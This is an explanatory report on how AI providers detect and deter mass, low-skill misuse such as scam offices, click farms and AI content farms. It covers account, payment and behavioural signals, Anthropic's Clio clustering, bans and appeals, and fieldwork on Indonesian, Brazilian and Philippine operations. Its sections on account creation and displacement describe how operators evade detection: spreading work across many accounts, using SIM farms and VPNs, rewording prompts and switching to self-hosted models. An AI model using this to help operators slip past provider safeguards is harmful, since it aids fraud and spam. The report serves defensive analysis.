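# Detecting and deterring scaled low-skill misuse of commercial AI models

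## What scaled low-skill misuse is and what a provider can see

Scaled low-skill misuse is harmful or rule-breaking use of an AI model that needs no special expertise and makes money through volume. It usually produces scam messages, fake personas, spam and junk web pages, each of which earns almost nothing, so the people behind it produce thousands. Two of the trades involved are older than language models. Click farms sell fake followers, likes, views or comments, and content farms publish large amounts of cheap material for advertising money or platform payouts. Such businesses can now buy writing, translation and pictures from a provider, a company that runs an AI model and sells access to it through an app or a programming interface (API). An API lets a customer's own software send requests to the model.

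Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, classified 191 cases of misuse that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Most exploited easily accessible features and took minimal technical expertise. One tactic they list is "scaling and amplification", the use of a model to automate or multiply a workflow, which operators often combine with invented online personas. They warn that less noticeable harms may get less coverage, so their sample probably undercounts spam and junk content.

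### Where the subject ends

Providers' rules cover conduct and do not mention skill. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes closest to naming the subject in its help page on agents (models that carry out tasks through other software), *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*. The page's examples of "scaled abuse" include click farming, artificial likes and comments, manipulating polls and traffic figures, and running many accounts to evade detection. The list also includes attacks that flood a server with traffic, so it is broader than the definition used here.

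Expert misuse is at the other end. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group, apparently tied to the Russian state, whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product caught it. One such success can be worth a great deal, so a defender wants to prevent every one. A scam office makes a thin margin over many attempts, so a defender can hurt it just by making each attempt more expensive. Skill is becoming a poor way to tell the two apart. Anthropic found individual criminals running campaigns against many victims that would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. The business model is a better test, because scaled low-skill misuse consists of many cheap, similar outputs, each worth little.

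Scaled misuse is harder to distinguish from lawful mass production of poor content. Google's *Spam policies for Google web search* defines "scaled content abuse" as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users, "no matter how it's created". Google penalizes such pages by ranking them lower or removing them from results. A publisher can therefore fill a website with poor machine-written recipes, break no law, and lose only its search traffic. Whether it also breaks an AI provider's rules depends largely on deception. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids spam, scams, fake reviews, and networks of sites that hide their common source. It also forbids getting around other platforms' terms, which could cover a content farm built to evade Google's spam policies. Dull pages published under an honest name and written for readers are outside the scope of this report,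 however many there are.

### A ten-person office

In an invented example, ten people in a rented office run three hundred fake dating profiles. They write to strangers abroad, keep up the conversation for weeks, and then ask for money. None of them can program, and only two speak the language of the people they write to.

The workers use a model to translate their messages and the targets' replies, and to write a biography for each profile, such as a widowed engineer with a daughter and a fondness for hiking. When a target writes back, a worker pastes the message in and asks for a reply in the engineer's voice. An image model makes the engineer's holiday photographs. The manager uses the same subscription for shift rosters, notices to staff and job advertisements. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) and *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describe real scam networks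 that used models for translation, invented biographies, replies in a persona's voice and office paperwork. The images reported from the 2026 network were forged passports and legal notices, fake trading screens and job advertisements, rather than holiday photographs.

The scam office could run without a model, but it would work more slowly and its messages would have worse grammar. The model does not supply the dating accounts, the phones, the bank accounts that receive the money, or the ten people. OpenAI observed that most of the scammers it banned had added AI to methods they already used.

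### The life of an account

Suppose the office opens forty accounts with one provider so that no single account looks busy. The provider has records of each account from the day it opens.

According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the details a user types in at sign-up include a name, contact details and a date of birth. The browser or device automatically sends the network (IP) address, the browser's type and settings, the device's name and identifiers, the time zone and the time of the request. A worker can easily invent the typed details, but it is harder to make forty sign-ups look unrelated when they come from the same few computers in one afternoon. Evidence of how an account was created and how it connects is called an account-level signal.

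A phone check may follow. OpenAI does not generally require one for ChatGPT, according to its *What does phone verification look like?*, but it does require one before a user generates a first API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's software. OpenAI sends the verification code by text message or, in some countries, by WhatsApp. It refuses landlines and internet-based numbers because it associates them with fraud. It accepts a number for verification no more than three times, according to its *How many times can I use the same phone number*. If the office wanted forty API accounts, it would need at least fourteen mobile numbers. That would be inconvenient for ten people but easy for the owner of a SIM farm, a bank of many SIM cards that receives such codes in bulk. The cap can also produce false positives, legitimate accounts that the provider wrongly treats as abusive, because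 telephone companies recycle numbers and a newcomer may inherit one that strangers have used up. OpenAI's *Phone only signups* offers such a person no workaround beyond contacting support or waiting.

If the office pays, it leaves a payment signal, which is evidence from how an account is paid for, such as one card behind a dozen accounts, a string of single-use virtual cards, or a card whose real owner later disputes the charge. OpenAI keeps payment information and a transaction history, and may retain them for accounting after a user deletes the account. An account that stays on the free plan leaves no payment signal.

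Every later visit adds a connection record. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* says the company receives the user's internet provider or mobile operator and a location inferred from the IP address. People misusing the service hide behind virtual private networks (VPNs), which replace the user's address with a shared one. That shared address can also help link cases. Anthropic noticed the same commercial VPN exit in two of three related surveillance cases. But many honest customers may use the same exit, so a shared address warrants further investigation but is a poor reason for a ban.

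A provider can also see how accounts are used, through the text of requests and answers, the files, and the hours of activity. From these it derives behavioural signals, such as volume, timing, repeated instructions and similarity to other accounts. For example, it might find three hundred personas who are all widowed engineers with daughters, or forty accounts that all go quiet at the same time for lunch.

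How much of this a provider can read depends on how the customer accesses the model. OpenAI's privacy policy does not cover content it processes for business customers, including those on the API, and it handles that content under separate agreements. Anthropic excludes some accounts from its pattern analysis, including those of trusted organisations whose contracts forbid it to retain their data. If the office uses another firm's app built on the provider's model, the provider may know very little about the office, even if it knows the firm well.

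A review begins when something draws attention to an account. Leads can come from the company's own detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and open sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. Outside tips can matter a great deal because the victims are on other companies' platforms. In OpenAI's 2026 scam case, the lead came from WhatsApp. Investigators then try to work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is.

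After banning an account, OpenAI may retain its data to protect its services from further abuse. The company can then compare later accounts with the records of the forty it closed.

### Why one request looks harmless

A worker in a scam office asks a model to translate "I had a long day at the hospital and I kept thinking of you" into Spanish. A nurse with a boyfriend in Madrid might ask for the same thing. No filter can tell the two apart from that sentence alone. OpenAI calls such cases the "gray zone" and gives translation, code changes and website building as examples. It says that it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated interactions.

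*Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's tool for finding such patterns. One model summarises each conversation, and a second converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then uses these numbers to sort the summaries into a chosen number of groups, and a model labels each group. For safety work, authorised staff can trace a group back to the accounts in it.

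In one case, the tool found a large group of conversations across many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic's staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to draw the model into sexual role-play. Anthropic does not usually ban an account for one such violation, but it banned these because they were coordinated. *Clio* also reports that several such attempts used formats that a search for matching text would have missed. An operator can create this kind of variation by having a model reword the prompt.

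The company chose these examples, which date from 2024, and gave no counts or error rates, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does. Its weakness is that honest people's conversations also resemble one another. When Anthropic checked its separate safety classifiers (programs that flag suspect conversations), it found that they had wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted help with a résumé, programmers with questions about security, and Dungeons & Dragons players calculating a paladin's damage. A group of similar conversations is likewise only a lead, and Anthropic does not ban anyone automatically because of one. The tool also cannot determine what a user intends or pick out a single rare act of misuse. Missing rare acts matters less here than in expert misuse, because the office needs volume to make money and such a tool is good at finding volume, provided the office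 has not spread its work across several companies.

### What a provider can do

Refusal is the mildest action, and it affects only one request. It works when the request is openly criminal but does nothing about the nurse's sentence. A rate limit caps how much an account can do in a given time. This reduces volume, which is the source of the profit, but the office can respond by opening more accounts, so the limit's effect depends on how much an extra account costs. Anthropic may also throttle, limit or suspend users' access as a step between warning and banning them.

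An identity check makes an account much harder to get. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks an individual for a physical government-issued photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and asks an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number as well. An outside firm, Persona, holds the images. So far, Anthropic applies the check to only a few uses. Every honest person who goes through it gives up some privacy, and a determined group can still evade it by paying someone else to show a passport.

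Providers commonly enforce their rules with bans, and they issue them in very large numbers. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The January edition of the same report gave 1.45 million for the previous half-year. The company does not break down the totals by reason, and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists sign-up from an unsupported country as one ground for a ban, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 11.4 million accounts belonged to operations like the office. Nor can they tell from the almost eightfold rise whether abuse grew or detection improved. Banned users lodged 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, which is about one appeal in ten but fewer than one ban in 250. The smaller figure is not the false-positive rate, since some honest users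 will have left without appealing.

The provider can also refer a case to other firms or to the police. OpenAI reserves the right to share personal data with authorities and "industry peers" when it finds a violation of its terms. Referral is the only action on the list that can reach the office's dating profiles, telephones, bank accounts and manager, which are all outside the provider's systems.

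### Where a banned operator can go

Displacement occurs when a blocked operator moves to another account, provider, model or method instead of stopping. Enforcement can still be useful when this happens, because the operator loses at least some time with each move. How much a ban achieves depends on how much the operator loses. Where the operator goes also affects how much of its activity anyone can still see.

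The nearest option is a new account with the same provider. OpenAI reports that scam centres very often try to restart after a disruption, changing some of their behaviour. The provider keeps its full view of the activity and also has the records of the old accounts. The office could instead use an access reseller, a service that pools many accounts with a provider and sells their use to others. This costs the office a fee and makes its activity harder for the provider to distinguish, because the reseller's accounts mix many customers' work. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits both routes.

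A rival provider has no history of the office unless the first one has shared what it knows. Many operators don't even need to switch providers, because they already use several companies' products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different points in their work. Each provider then sees only part of the pattern, and a ban by one removes only one of the operator's tools.

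Open-weight models change the problem more deeply, because anyone can download their parameters, the numbers a model acquires in training, and run them beyond the maker's control. The office might rent such a model from a hosting company, which could still examine the account, payment and connection, though it may have less reason or fewer staff to do so. Or the office might self-host, running the model on hardware it owns or rents. Then no provider can see the prompts, refuse them, or slow down or ban the office. Anthropic met this limit in a case far from low-skill fraud, when it banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a telephone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so the ban stopped the design work but did not affect the system. Self-hosting takes some money and technical competence, and the ten people in the office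 chose this work partly because it required neither.

The last option is to work by hand. The workers go back to phrasebooks and copied scripts, or the manager hires people who speak the language. The provider has removed its model from the fraud, but the fraud continues as fast as ten people can type.

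## Fieldwork on click farms and follower sellers

Researchers have interviewed people who run and staff real businesses that, like the invented ten-person scam office, depend on volume. Most of this fieldwork concerns fake followers, paid clicking and paid political posting, and most of it predates ChatGPT. It describes who does the work, who pays them and what they do all day, and so indicates which tasks they might hand to a language model.

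*Illicit Economies of the Internet*, by the anthropologist Johan Lindquist (2018), draws on interviews with several dozen people in the Indonesian follower trade. A search for *jual follower* ("sell follower") brings up a wide range of sellers, who answer on WhatsApp. Most are men under thirty, either students or recent college dropouts, and their parents tend to be teachers, office workers or small entrepreneurs. They learned the trade from YouTube tutorials, internet forums and Google Translate. Many started as teenagers, selling accounts for games such as World of Warcraft.

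### Herman and his resellers

Lindquist's main case is Herman, a man in his early thirties who lives in Tangerang, on the western side of greater Jakarta. Herman left college without a degree and taught himself basic programming in internet cafés. He began selling Twitter followers around 2012 and later moved mainly to Instagram. He uses second-hand computers, a server in Singapore, a program that he rents from a programmer, and a rotating proxy service, which sends his traffic through a changing set of network addresses.

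He runs a website with about 800 registered resellers, around 400 of them active, and turns over roughly 15,000 US dollars a month. Even if all of that came from the active resellers, they would spend on average less than 40 dollars a month each. Resellers often make a profit of at least 100 percent, so the average one might clear 40 dollars or somewhat more, in a region where the minimum wage was about 250 dollars. This fits Lindquist's observation that many of them sell followers temporarily or on the side.

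Suppose a clothes shop in Jakarta wants a thousand more Instagram followers. The owner messages a reseller, who may run the whole business from a phone and has prepaid credit on Herman's site. The reseller logs in, picks a type of follower from a long menu (female, Indonesian and Brazilian followers are priced separately) and enters the shop's Instagram username.

If the shop wants *aktif* followers, the trade's term for accounts that belong to real Indonesians, Herman can supply them himself. He has several thousand, which he gets through exchange sites or through sites that offer people free followers in return for their usernames and passwords. The supply is unreliable because the owners may change their passwords or unfollow the shop.

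*Pasif* followers are fake accounts that software creates and runs, and Herman buys them from abroad. His site sends the order through an API to an engagement panel, a website where resellers order followers or likes in bulk (the trade calls it an SMM panel, for "social media marketing"). Connecting the site to the panel takes no programming skill, and nobody in Herman's house has to handle the order. The followers then arrive at the shop's account gradually.

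Herman knows little about where the panel gets its followers. Sellers like him guess that the foreign panels are resellers too, and that the followers are made somewhere with more programmers, perhaps India, Russia or Turkey. Another popular theory is that Instagram makes them. Lindquist never entirely convinced Herman that he was not spying for Instagram.

An order for fake followers may pass through several nearly identical reseller panels before it reaches anyone who controls a fake account. Paquet-Clouston and Bilodeau (2018), in *Uncovering the wholesale industry of social media fraud*, studied the wholesale end of this trade, including Linux/Moose, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that relayed traffic to social networks. Their employer, the security company GoSecure, reports that panel owners struggled to find a botnet to supply them and often connected to a cheaper panel instead.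 About two-thirds of the 343 panels in its sample used much the same software components.

Complaints go back the other way, and if more than half of the followers disappear within 30 days, Herman replaces them free of charge. Replacing accounts that Instagram removes is thus an ordinary business expense for him, and he has presumably allowed for it in his prices. Security updates are more serious. According to Lindquist, each one Instagram introduces stops the whole international market for a while, and sellers who cannot program have to wait for somebody who can.

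### The sweatshop question

Lindquist thinks it is mostly wrong to picture a click farm as a building in a poor country where badly paid people click all day, and he cites Herman's staff as evidence. A 2014 *Washington Post* article suggested this picture with its headline, "Click farms are the new sweatshops".

Eight people work in shifts around the clock on the top floor of Herman's house. One group answers questions from resellers and buyers, mainly on WhatsApp, and handles orders where followers were not delivered. Another produces price lists, spreads them through many Instagram accounts and experiments with ways to reach the top of hashtags such as #jualfollower. Software does the clicking, and the staff enter data by hand only when it breaks down.

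Most of Herman's employees are his friends, neighbours or relatives. Their salaries and frequent bonuses add up to more than the legal minimum wage. Most also resell followers themselves, and it is not unusual for one to leave and start a business. Lindquist describes these as unstable patron-client relationships that depend on trust and intimacy as well as wages. He acknowledges that they are unequal, since Herman keeps most of the profits. Eight salaries at the minimum wage would cost about 2,000 dollars a month, less than a seventh of the turnover, although Herman must also pay for followers, proxies, software and the server.

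Lindquist later worked with Esther Weltevrede of the University of Amsterdam on research that reached beyond Indonesia. In *The platformization of the follower factory* (2024), they argue that automation has turned the supposed factory into a layered market. Panels sell to resellers, who may sell to other resellers, and software carries the orders between them. A reseller who no longer has to deliver by hand can take on many more customers, and then needs people for marketing and customer service, the jobs on Herman's top floor. Lindquist and Weltevrede call this market a "para-platform" ecosystem because it runs alongside the social media platforms and cannot exist without their users and infrastructure.

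*Negotiating Authenticity in the Market for Fake Followers on Social Media*, published by the Social Science Research Council, also includes interviews with people closer to production. A Moroccan supplier recalls that he could once transfer 200,000 followers in a day, but after a major Instagram update he had to work out by trial and error how quickly he could add them. A Turkish supplier explains that nobody will buy an account without profile photos and posts. Both sound more like tinkerers than overseers, but they were describing their own businesses, and employers are rarely the best source on how they treat their staff.

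### Paid by the click in Brazil

The sweatshop comparison fits better in Brazil. Grohmann, Aquino and colleagues studied websites that pay people to like, comment on and follow social media profiles (*Plataformas de fazendas de cliques*, 2022). Between October 2020 and January 2022 they interviewed workers and observed four of the sites, along with the WhatsApp groups, Facebook groups and YouTube channels around them. When a customer orders "real followers", the site's software divides the order into tasks for people at home with phones.

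The typical worker was a woman with a history of informal jobs. Some had lost work in the pandemic, or their husbands had. Some started on a borrowed phone and used their earnings to buy their first. One site paid R$0.01 (one Brazilian centavo) per action until March 2021, when it cut the rate to R$0.006. DigiLabour, Grohmann's research lab, reports a lowest rate of US$0.0012. Some women worked about twelve hours a day, and one said she worked more than she would in a formal job.

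Workers also bear the risk of enforcement. When Instagram blocks a worker's profile, the click-farm site cannot check the task, so it does not pay. One woman had lost more than 200 reais this way, which is the pay for over 33,000 tasks at the lower rate.

These rates push people towards fake accounts. One site advises workers that about 30 actions an hour is a safe pace, which would earn R$0.18 an hour on a single account. Some workers therefore run as many as 200 profiles at once. At 30 actions each, that is 6,000 actions an hour, or more than one a second, which no one can do by hand. So workers buy bots that can operate up to 300 accounts and carry out the tasks automatically, even for customers who paid extra to avoid bots. One worker told the researchers that only people with bots were still making money.

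The sites publicly forbid fake accounts, but they ask newcomers how many accounts they want to use. Each profile must have a human photo, at least 60 followers and at least four posts. Workers trade ready-made profiles in WhatsApp groups, where one seller charges R$1.50, which is what workers earn for 250 tasks. A few generated faces for their profiles with the AI website This Person Does Not Exist. The sites eventually began selling their own bots.

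*Click farm platforms* (2022), a study by the same team that also covers Colombia, finds that YouTubers train newcomers and bring them into the work. It treats the trade in accounts, photos and bots as a new version of the region's old resale markets. YouTubers also helped organise what Grohmann and colleagues call the first strike on Brazilian click farms, after the pay cut of March 2021. One proposal was for everybody to unfollow the customers at once, so that the customers would complain to the sites.

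Lindquist and Grohmann disagree less than it first appears, because they studied different jobs. Herman's employees sell followers, while the Brazilian women follow accounts themselves for sites that pay by the click. A seller can live on the difference between the buying and selling prices, but a worker paid by the click earns only from clicking, which a bot can do more cheaply. In both countries, automation is replacing the manual work that gave click farms their name.

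### Paid political posting

Political campaigns also buy fake accounts in bulk, but they want the accounts to post opinions as well as inflate numbers. Posting opinions takes more judgement than clicking, so this work is at the edge of low-skill misuse. Researchers have also recorded the clearest chains of command in this kind of work.

*Architects of Networked Disinformation* (Ong and Cabañes, 2018) describes a hierarchy in the Philippines with advertising and public relations strategists at the top. They hire anonymous influencers and better-known personalities, whose posts fake-account operators then like and share. The small sample consisted of six executives, five anonymous influencers and nine fake-account operators, according to Coconuts' *Advertising and PR executives are leading the Philippines’ troll armies*. Many of the operators did it for the money, while the executives mostly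 wanted prestige as pioneers of a new industry. In their summary for the news site Rappler, the researchers add that the business pays best at the top. Some people at the bottom earn nothing extra. A later report by Ong and Cabañes for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence describes politicians' office staff whose chiefs expect them to do troll work on top of their official duties.

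Indonesian campaigns have a looser structure. In *Organisation and funding of social media propaganda*, Wijayanto and Berenschot report on 78 interviews with participants. A coordinator deals with the client and recruits "buzzers", who each run between ten and three hundred anonymous Twitter accounts. Content creators supply the slogans and pictures, and some paid influencers also take part. The group usually breaks up when the campaign ends. *The Infrastructure of Domestic Influence Operations* (2026), based on 52 interviews, also finds temporary teams of freelancers and traces this structure to the country's election campaigns.

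These freelancers have little in common with the Brazilian clickers. Only eight of the 78 were women, and 65 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. Buzzers generally earn a fee per account. One with 35 accounts made two to three million rupiah a month (roughly 130 to 200 US dollars), and a coordinator responsible for 65 accounts made 13 million (nearly 900 dollars). The motive is often just money. Alizen and Fajar, in *Election campaigns and cyber troops*, describe a man who did not care who won but made pictures and memes for President Joko Widodo's 2019 campaign for four million rupiah a month.

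By 2023 at least one group had become an ordinary employer. *Transformative Working-Class Labor in Indonesia's Political Influence Operations* describes the anthropologist Pradipa Rasidi's time in a firm of about 28 people that called itself a digital marketing consultancy. Its registered address was in Jakarta's business district, but the staff worked in an unmarked two-storey house near Tangerang. They ran fake news sites, built up stocks of false accounts and bought SIM cards under false identities. Most had been factory hands, drivers, couriers or cleaners. Informal jobs of that sort paid about 1.5 million rupiah a month on average, while the minimum wage for factory work was 4.8 million. New operators of fake accounts earned only slightly more than the average for manual jobs. They stayed for the flexible hours, the chance of promotion and a job title that would look respectable on a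 later application.

When Rasidi visited, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the firm was already trying it out. Buzzer groups had relied on former journalists or professional copywriters to produce fluent articles for their fake news sites. With ChatGPT, less experienced staff could write them. The firm was also using it to keep clients' Wikipedia pages flattering, with genuine but carefully selected news sources. It still needed people for the SIM cards and false accounts.

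### Where the sellers and buyers are

Earlier research placed most click farms in Asia and most of their customers in North America and Europe. According to *Shadow Economies of the Internet*, Stockholm University's description of his project, Lindquist set out to question that division. Most of the sellers he studied lived around Jakarta, some lived in university cities and one was in Amsterdam. Many sold only to Indonesians, mainly because their English was poor, though they hoped for foreign customers. The fake accounts came from abroad.

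Brazil's trade is almost entirely domestic. The sites are based in cities such as Goiânia and Santa Rosa, the tasks are in Portuguese, and nearly all the customers Grohmann and colleagues could identify were Brazilian. Most of these customers were influencers, many of them personal trainers and CrossFit instructors, and a few were politicians or footballers. Political posting is also domestic, because it is aimed at Brazilian voters.

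Language explains much of this pattern, but a seller who can use a language model to write to customers in good English has less reason to stay in the Indonesian market. An AI provider could in any case infer little from a user's country, since honest users far outnumber dishonest ones in the same countries.

The supply of workers depends more on what other jobs are available. Herman and his competitors had taught themselves skills that the local labour market did not reward. A former machine operator told Rasidi that getting a factory job in the industrial area of Cikarang had meant paying an employment agency five million rupiah, more than a month's minimum wage. Starting in the follower trade costs far less. Herman needed used computers and rented software, and a Brazilian clicker can begin with somebody else's phone. These low costs also make it cheap to start again after a ban, although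 accumulated accounts and customers may be harder to replace.

### Who agreed to talk

Interviews are good evidence of how people divide the work and why they take it on. Click records would not have revealed that Herman's staff were his neighbours, or that a fake-account operator valued his job title. Interviews are much weaker evidence of how common any of this is. Lindquist used Indonesian search terms to find sellers, which favours those who sell to Indonesians. Rasidi picked his firm because its staff were young and working-class, so the contrast between them and the graduates in the earlier interviews does not prove that the industry changed. Grohmann and colleagues say that their sample of customers is not statistically representative.

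Sellers also exaggerate the quality of the followers they sell. Lindquist and Weltevrede bought Instagram followers and found that labels such as "super VIP real" made little difference to how the followers behaved or how long they lasted. In *Authenticity Governance and the Market for Social Media Engagements* (2024), they recommend combining several research methods because the trade is hidden from platforms and users as well as from researchers.

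Nobody can work out the size of the market from Herman's 15,000 dollars a month, because nobody knows how many sellers like him there are and adding up their revenues would count some of the same money more than once. If a shop pays a reseller ten dollars, the reseller pays Herman five and Herman pays a panel three, the three sellers' combined revenue is eighteen dollars, although the shop spent only ten.

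## Investigations of farms that publish AI-generated content

Content farms need a real audience because their money comes from advertisers, whereas a follower seller like Herman in Tangerang can fill an order without any real person looking at the result. Some farms post links on social media to their own websites, where a service such as Google AdSense places ads and pays the site's owner. Others join a scheme in which the platform pays for popular posts. RMIT's *The Repost #10* (2026) reports both methods among accounts that posted deepfakes of Australian politicians, with links being more common.

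Investigators usually start with published posts and trace them back to whoever made them. An AI provider has the prompts and account records but seldom learns where the text or images end up.

### Invented news by the thousand

"Slop" is now the usual word for mass-produced AI junk. In *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026) traced a network of 340 Facebook pages that publish invented stories about politics, celebrities and sport for readers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Europe. The network, which operates largely from Vietnam, has published 355,296 posts since 2025. On its busiest day, 4 May 2026, it published 3,919, or about 11.5 per page. Readers responded with more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, an average of about 270 per post, though a great many posts probably went unnoticed and a few did very well.

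The researchers linked the pages because operators had created and renamed them in batches at the same time, and because the same story appeared across the network with different people in it, sometimes politicians from opposing parties. The researchers also checked 5,894 posts from the pages aimed at Canadians and found 54 percent false or unsupported. Typically, the post took a real topic and added an invented quotation or statistic. A provider that looked only for false statements would therefore miss nearly half of these posts.

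The network makes its money from ads on its websites. Google's advertising systems and other automated exchanges place the ads, so Canadian companies and public bodies help pay for the operation without knowing it. CBC and Radio-Canada found the same arrangement at HTV, a Vietnamese company. According to a passage quoted in *Vietnamese firm targets Canadians with fake AI news for profit* (Downes, 2026), HTV's articles carried ads for fungus medication, the Bank of Montreal and tourism in Nova Scotia.

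A Belgian and Dutch investigation found an even larger operation, with over 750 pages and almost a million posts in two years. *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026), by Lead Stories, a fact-checking site that took part, says many of the pages appear to belong to a Vietnamese company named BeeUp, whose chief executive agreed to an interview on camera. The stories included gossip about soap operas and false reports that the Dutch king and the cyclist Eddy Merckx had died. Adding these pages to the 340 in the Canadian study could overstate the total, because the two teams may have counted some of the same ones.

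Video farms work in much the same way. In March 2026 the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates online disinformation, described 26 YouTube channels that pose as news outlets in English and Russian (DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*). Synthetic voices read most of the scripts, and five channels show AI-generated presenters at news desks. The videos mix real events with invented ones, such as a Russian attack that completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. DFRLab linked the channels because they posted near-identical videos, some still carrying another channel's branding, and because eight of them stopped posting at the same moment and later started again together.

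The channels have more than 1.8 billion lifetime views, but a single channel accounts for more than half of them. Some of the accounts are much older than the operation (the oldest dates from 2007), and DFRLab suspects that their owners converted them into content farms in 2025, so an unknown share of the views may have nothing to do with the war. DFRLab could not determine whether YouTube pays the channels, but it did see ads running on the videos, so at least YouTube was earning money from them.

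### What one page earns

Investigators have come closest to tracing the money at farms in South Asia. *Hate for profit* (2025) describes a joint investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom. ISD's analysts were monitoring hate speech against migrants in Britain when they noticed a small cluster of Facebook pages that seemed to be working together. They found more by following connections from known pages to new ones (snowball sampling) and checked each addition by hand. The pages shared advertising copy, fake British addresses and mistakes in English, such as "fallow" for "follow". One had belonged to a Mexican church before it began posting anti-migrant pictures.

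By November 2025 the analysts had identified 89 pages and 39 groups, with a combined audience of 1.6 million. The investigation led to a man in Sri Lanka who ran an "online academy" on making money from Facebook and whose training videos showed some of the same pages. Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* names him as Geeth Sooriyapura. He denies wrongdoing and says he only teaches people to earn money on Facebook.

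Sooriyapura once shared a screen showing that a single page had earned 1,400 US dollars in one month. Tamil Guardian puts this at around a third of the average yearly income in Sri Lanka, so the page made about four months' average income, at roughly 350 dollars a month. The tools cost little by comparison. In *‘Side job, self-employed, high-paid’* (Tang and Wikström, 2024), a creator in China described this kind of work as almost free. Even if the Sri Lankan page needed 100 dollars' worth of AI subscriptions, a generous estimate, it would still clear 1,300 dollars. If Facebook deleted it at the end of the month, its owner could earn nothing for another two months and still be ahead of the average over the three months.

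This calculation leaves out the cost of advertising, and 56 of the 89 pages bought ads on Meta's platforms. It also relies on one month that Sooriyapura chose to show, and he had a reason to show high earnings because he was selling courses. His claim to have earned 300,000 dollars in total deserves the same caution.

A man in Pakistan, who had less reason to boast, gave reporters a similar figure of around 1,500 dollars a month from one Facebook page, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026). The page, Britain Today, had 192,000 followers and posted anti-Muslim material for British readers. Meta paid him through its content monetisation programme, which pays creators from ads and adds bonuses for posts that do well. Reporters took much longer to find him than to find the pages. Frankie Goodway, an editor at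 the Bureau, says they had to build lists of coordinated accounts by hand, and argues that Meta could find the same patterns in minutes with its internal tools.

Researchers in China conducted an ethnography of people who make AI videos between 2023 and 2025 and published it in the journal *AI & Society*. Some creators reported earning 2,700 to 7,000 Australian dollars a month, and a typical one could make more than 50 videos a week, according to *Behind “AI slop”* (2026), a summary by the Australian research centre ADM+S. If the lower earners worked at that pace, they made at most about 12 Australian dollars per video. The creators study clips that have already gone viral, work out a formula, test it, and then produce it in bulk across several accounts. They lose almost nothing when a format fails, so they drop it.

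Reposting an identical clip seems to draw fewer views. *The 2026 World Cup, Anime Edition* (2026) tracked AI fan videos of footballers on Instagram and found that the second account to post a clip got a median of 29 percent of the first post's daily views, after adjusting for follower count. The videos were made by fans rather than farms, and the comparison does not prove that copying caused the drop, but it suggests why a farm might prefer to have a model produce a new version.

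### Courses and coaches

Most of these makers learned the work from somebody who was already doing it. The man in Pakistan paid other creators for lessons and watched YouTube tutorials, and now teaches students, for free, he says. Xiaonan, a Chinese entrepreneur interviewed by Tang and Wikström, started after an internet company laid him off. He runs six TikTok accounts and said he made over 5,500 US dollars from TikTok in one month. He also sells classes with two partners and charges for a chat group where he shares his best prompts, headlines and hashtags, and ways to avoid the platforms' rules. Many of his students are housewives, college students or unemployed people.

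Sooriyapura's videos show how to choose an audience, find a trending topic with ChatGPT and turn it into a post. Gizmodo found guides for sale on the marketplaces Fiverr and Gumroad, and Telegram channels full of simple English prompts for image generators, which people can copy without understanding why they work.

Coaches also have a reason to make the business look better than it is, because they get paid even if nobody looks at their students' posts. 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* describes a Hindi-language video in which Gyan Abhishek points at an AI picture of a starving man covered in insects. The picture had 700 likes, and he says it must have earned 100 dollars. He also quotes a rate of 100 dollars per thousand likes, at which it would have earned 70 dollars. Gizmodo gives a wider range, from a few cents for some posts to hundreds of dollars for others.

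*After One-Click Video* (2026) reports that after Anthropic released its model Opus 5.5 in September 2026, people discovered that it could write a program that draws every frame of an explainer video. "One-click video" tutorials and ready-made instruction packs soon appeared across the platforms. The paper comes from a team of professional video makers who used to need five days to make a five-minute science video and can now make three to five a day, with a person checking each one. A farm that skipped the checking could presumably make more.

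This training complicates the search for coordinated accounts. If forty accounts send a model the same long prompt, they may belong to one operator or to forty students who separately bought the same guide. Tamil Guardian says that the Sri Lankan pages belonged to Sooriyapura and to students of his academy. Banning the accounts may be right in both cases, but if they belong to students, the coach who sold the guide can recruit more, and the provider would do better to find the coach.

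### Posts their makers do not believe

The man behind Britain Today is a devout Muslim who also runs pages of Quran verses. He told the Bureau, in Urdu, that his English was poor, that he had not checked the videos' content, and that he cared only about how many views they got. One video showed an AI-generated Keir Starmer in Islamic dress using a racist term for Pakistanis. The reporters doubted that he could have missed all the visual clues, but he deleted many posts after a British Muslim reporter on the team explained their content to him.

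He may be an extreme case, but other farms show the same indifference. Sooriyapura teaches politics as one "niche" alongside religion, lifestyle and nail art, and recommends it because it spreads fastest. He told reporters that he targeted old people because they dislike immigrants. Some pages in the Sri Lankan network occasionally posted in favour of immigration, which ISD takes as further evidence of a commercial motive. The channels DFRLab investigated switched together from covering Armenia and Azerbaijan to covering Ukraine, and some later switched to Iran. PoliticsHome reports that administrators apparently based in Asia built up Facebook groups for supporters of the British party Restore Britain, then renamed some and used them to sell Fire Sticks and download codes.

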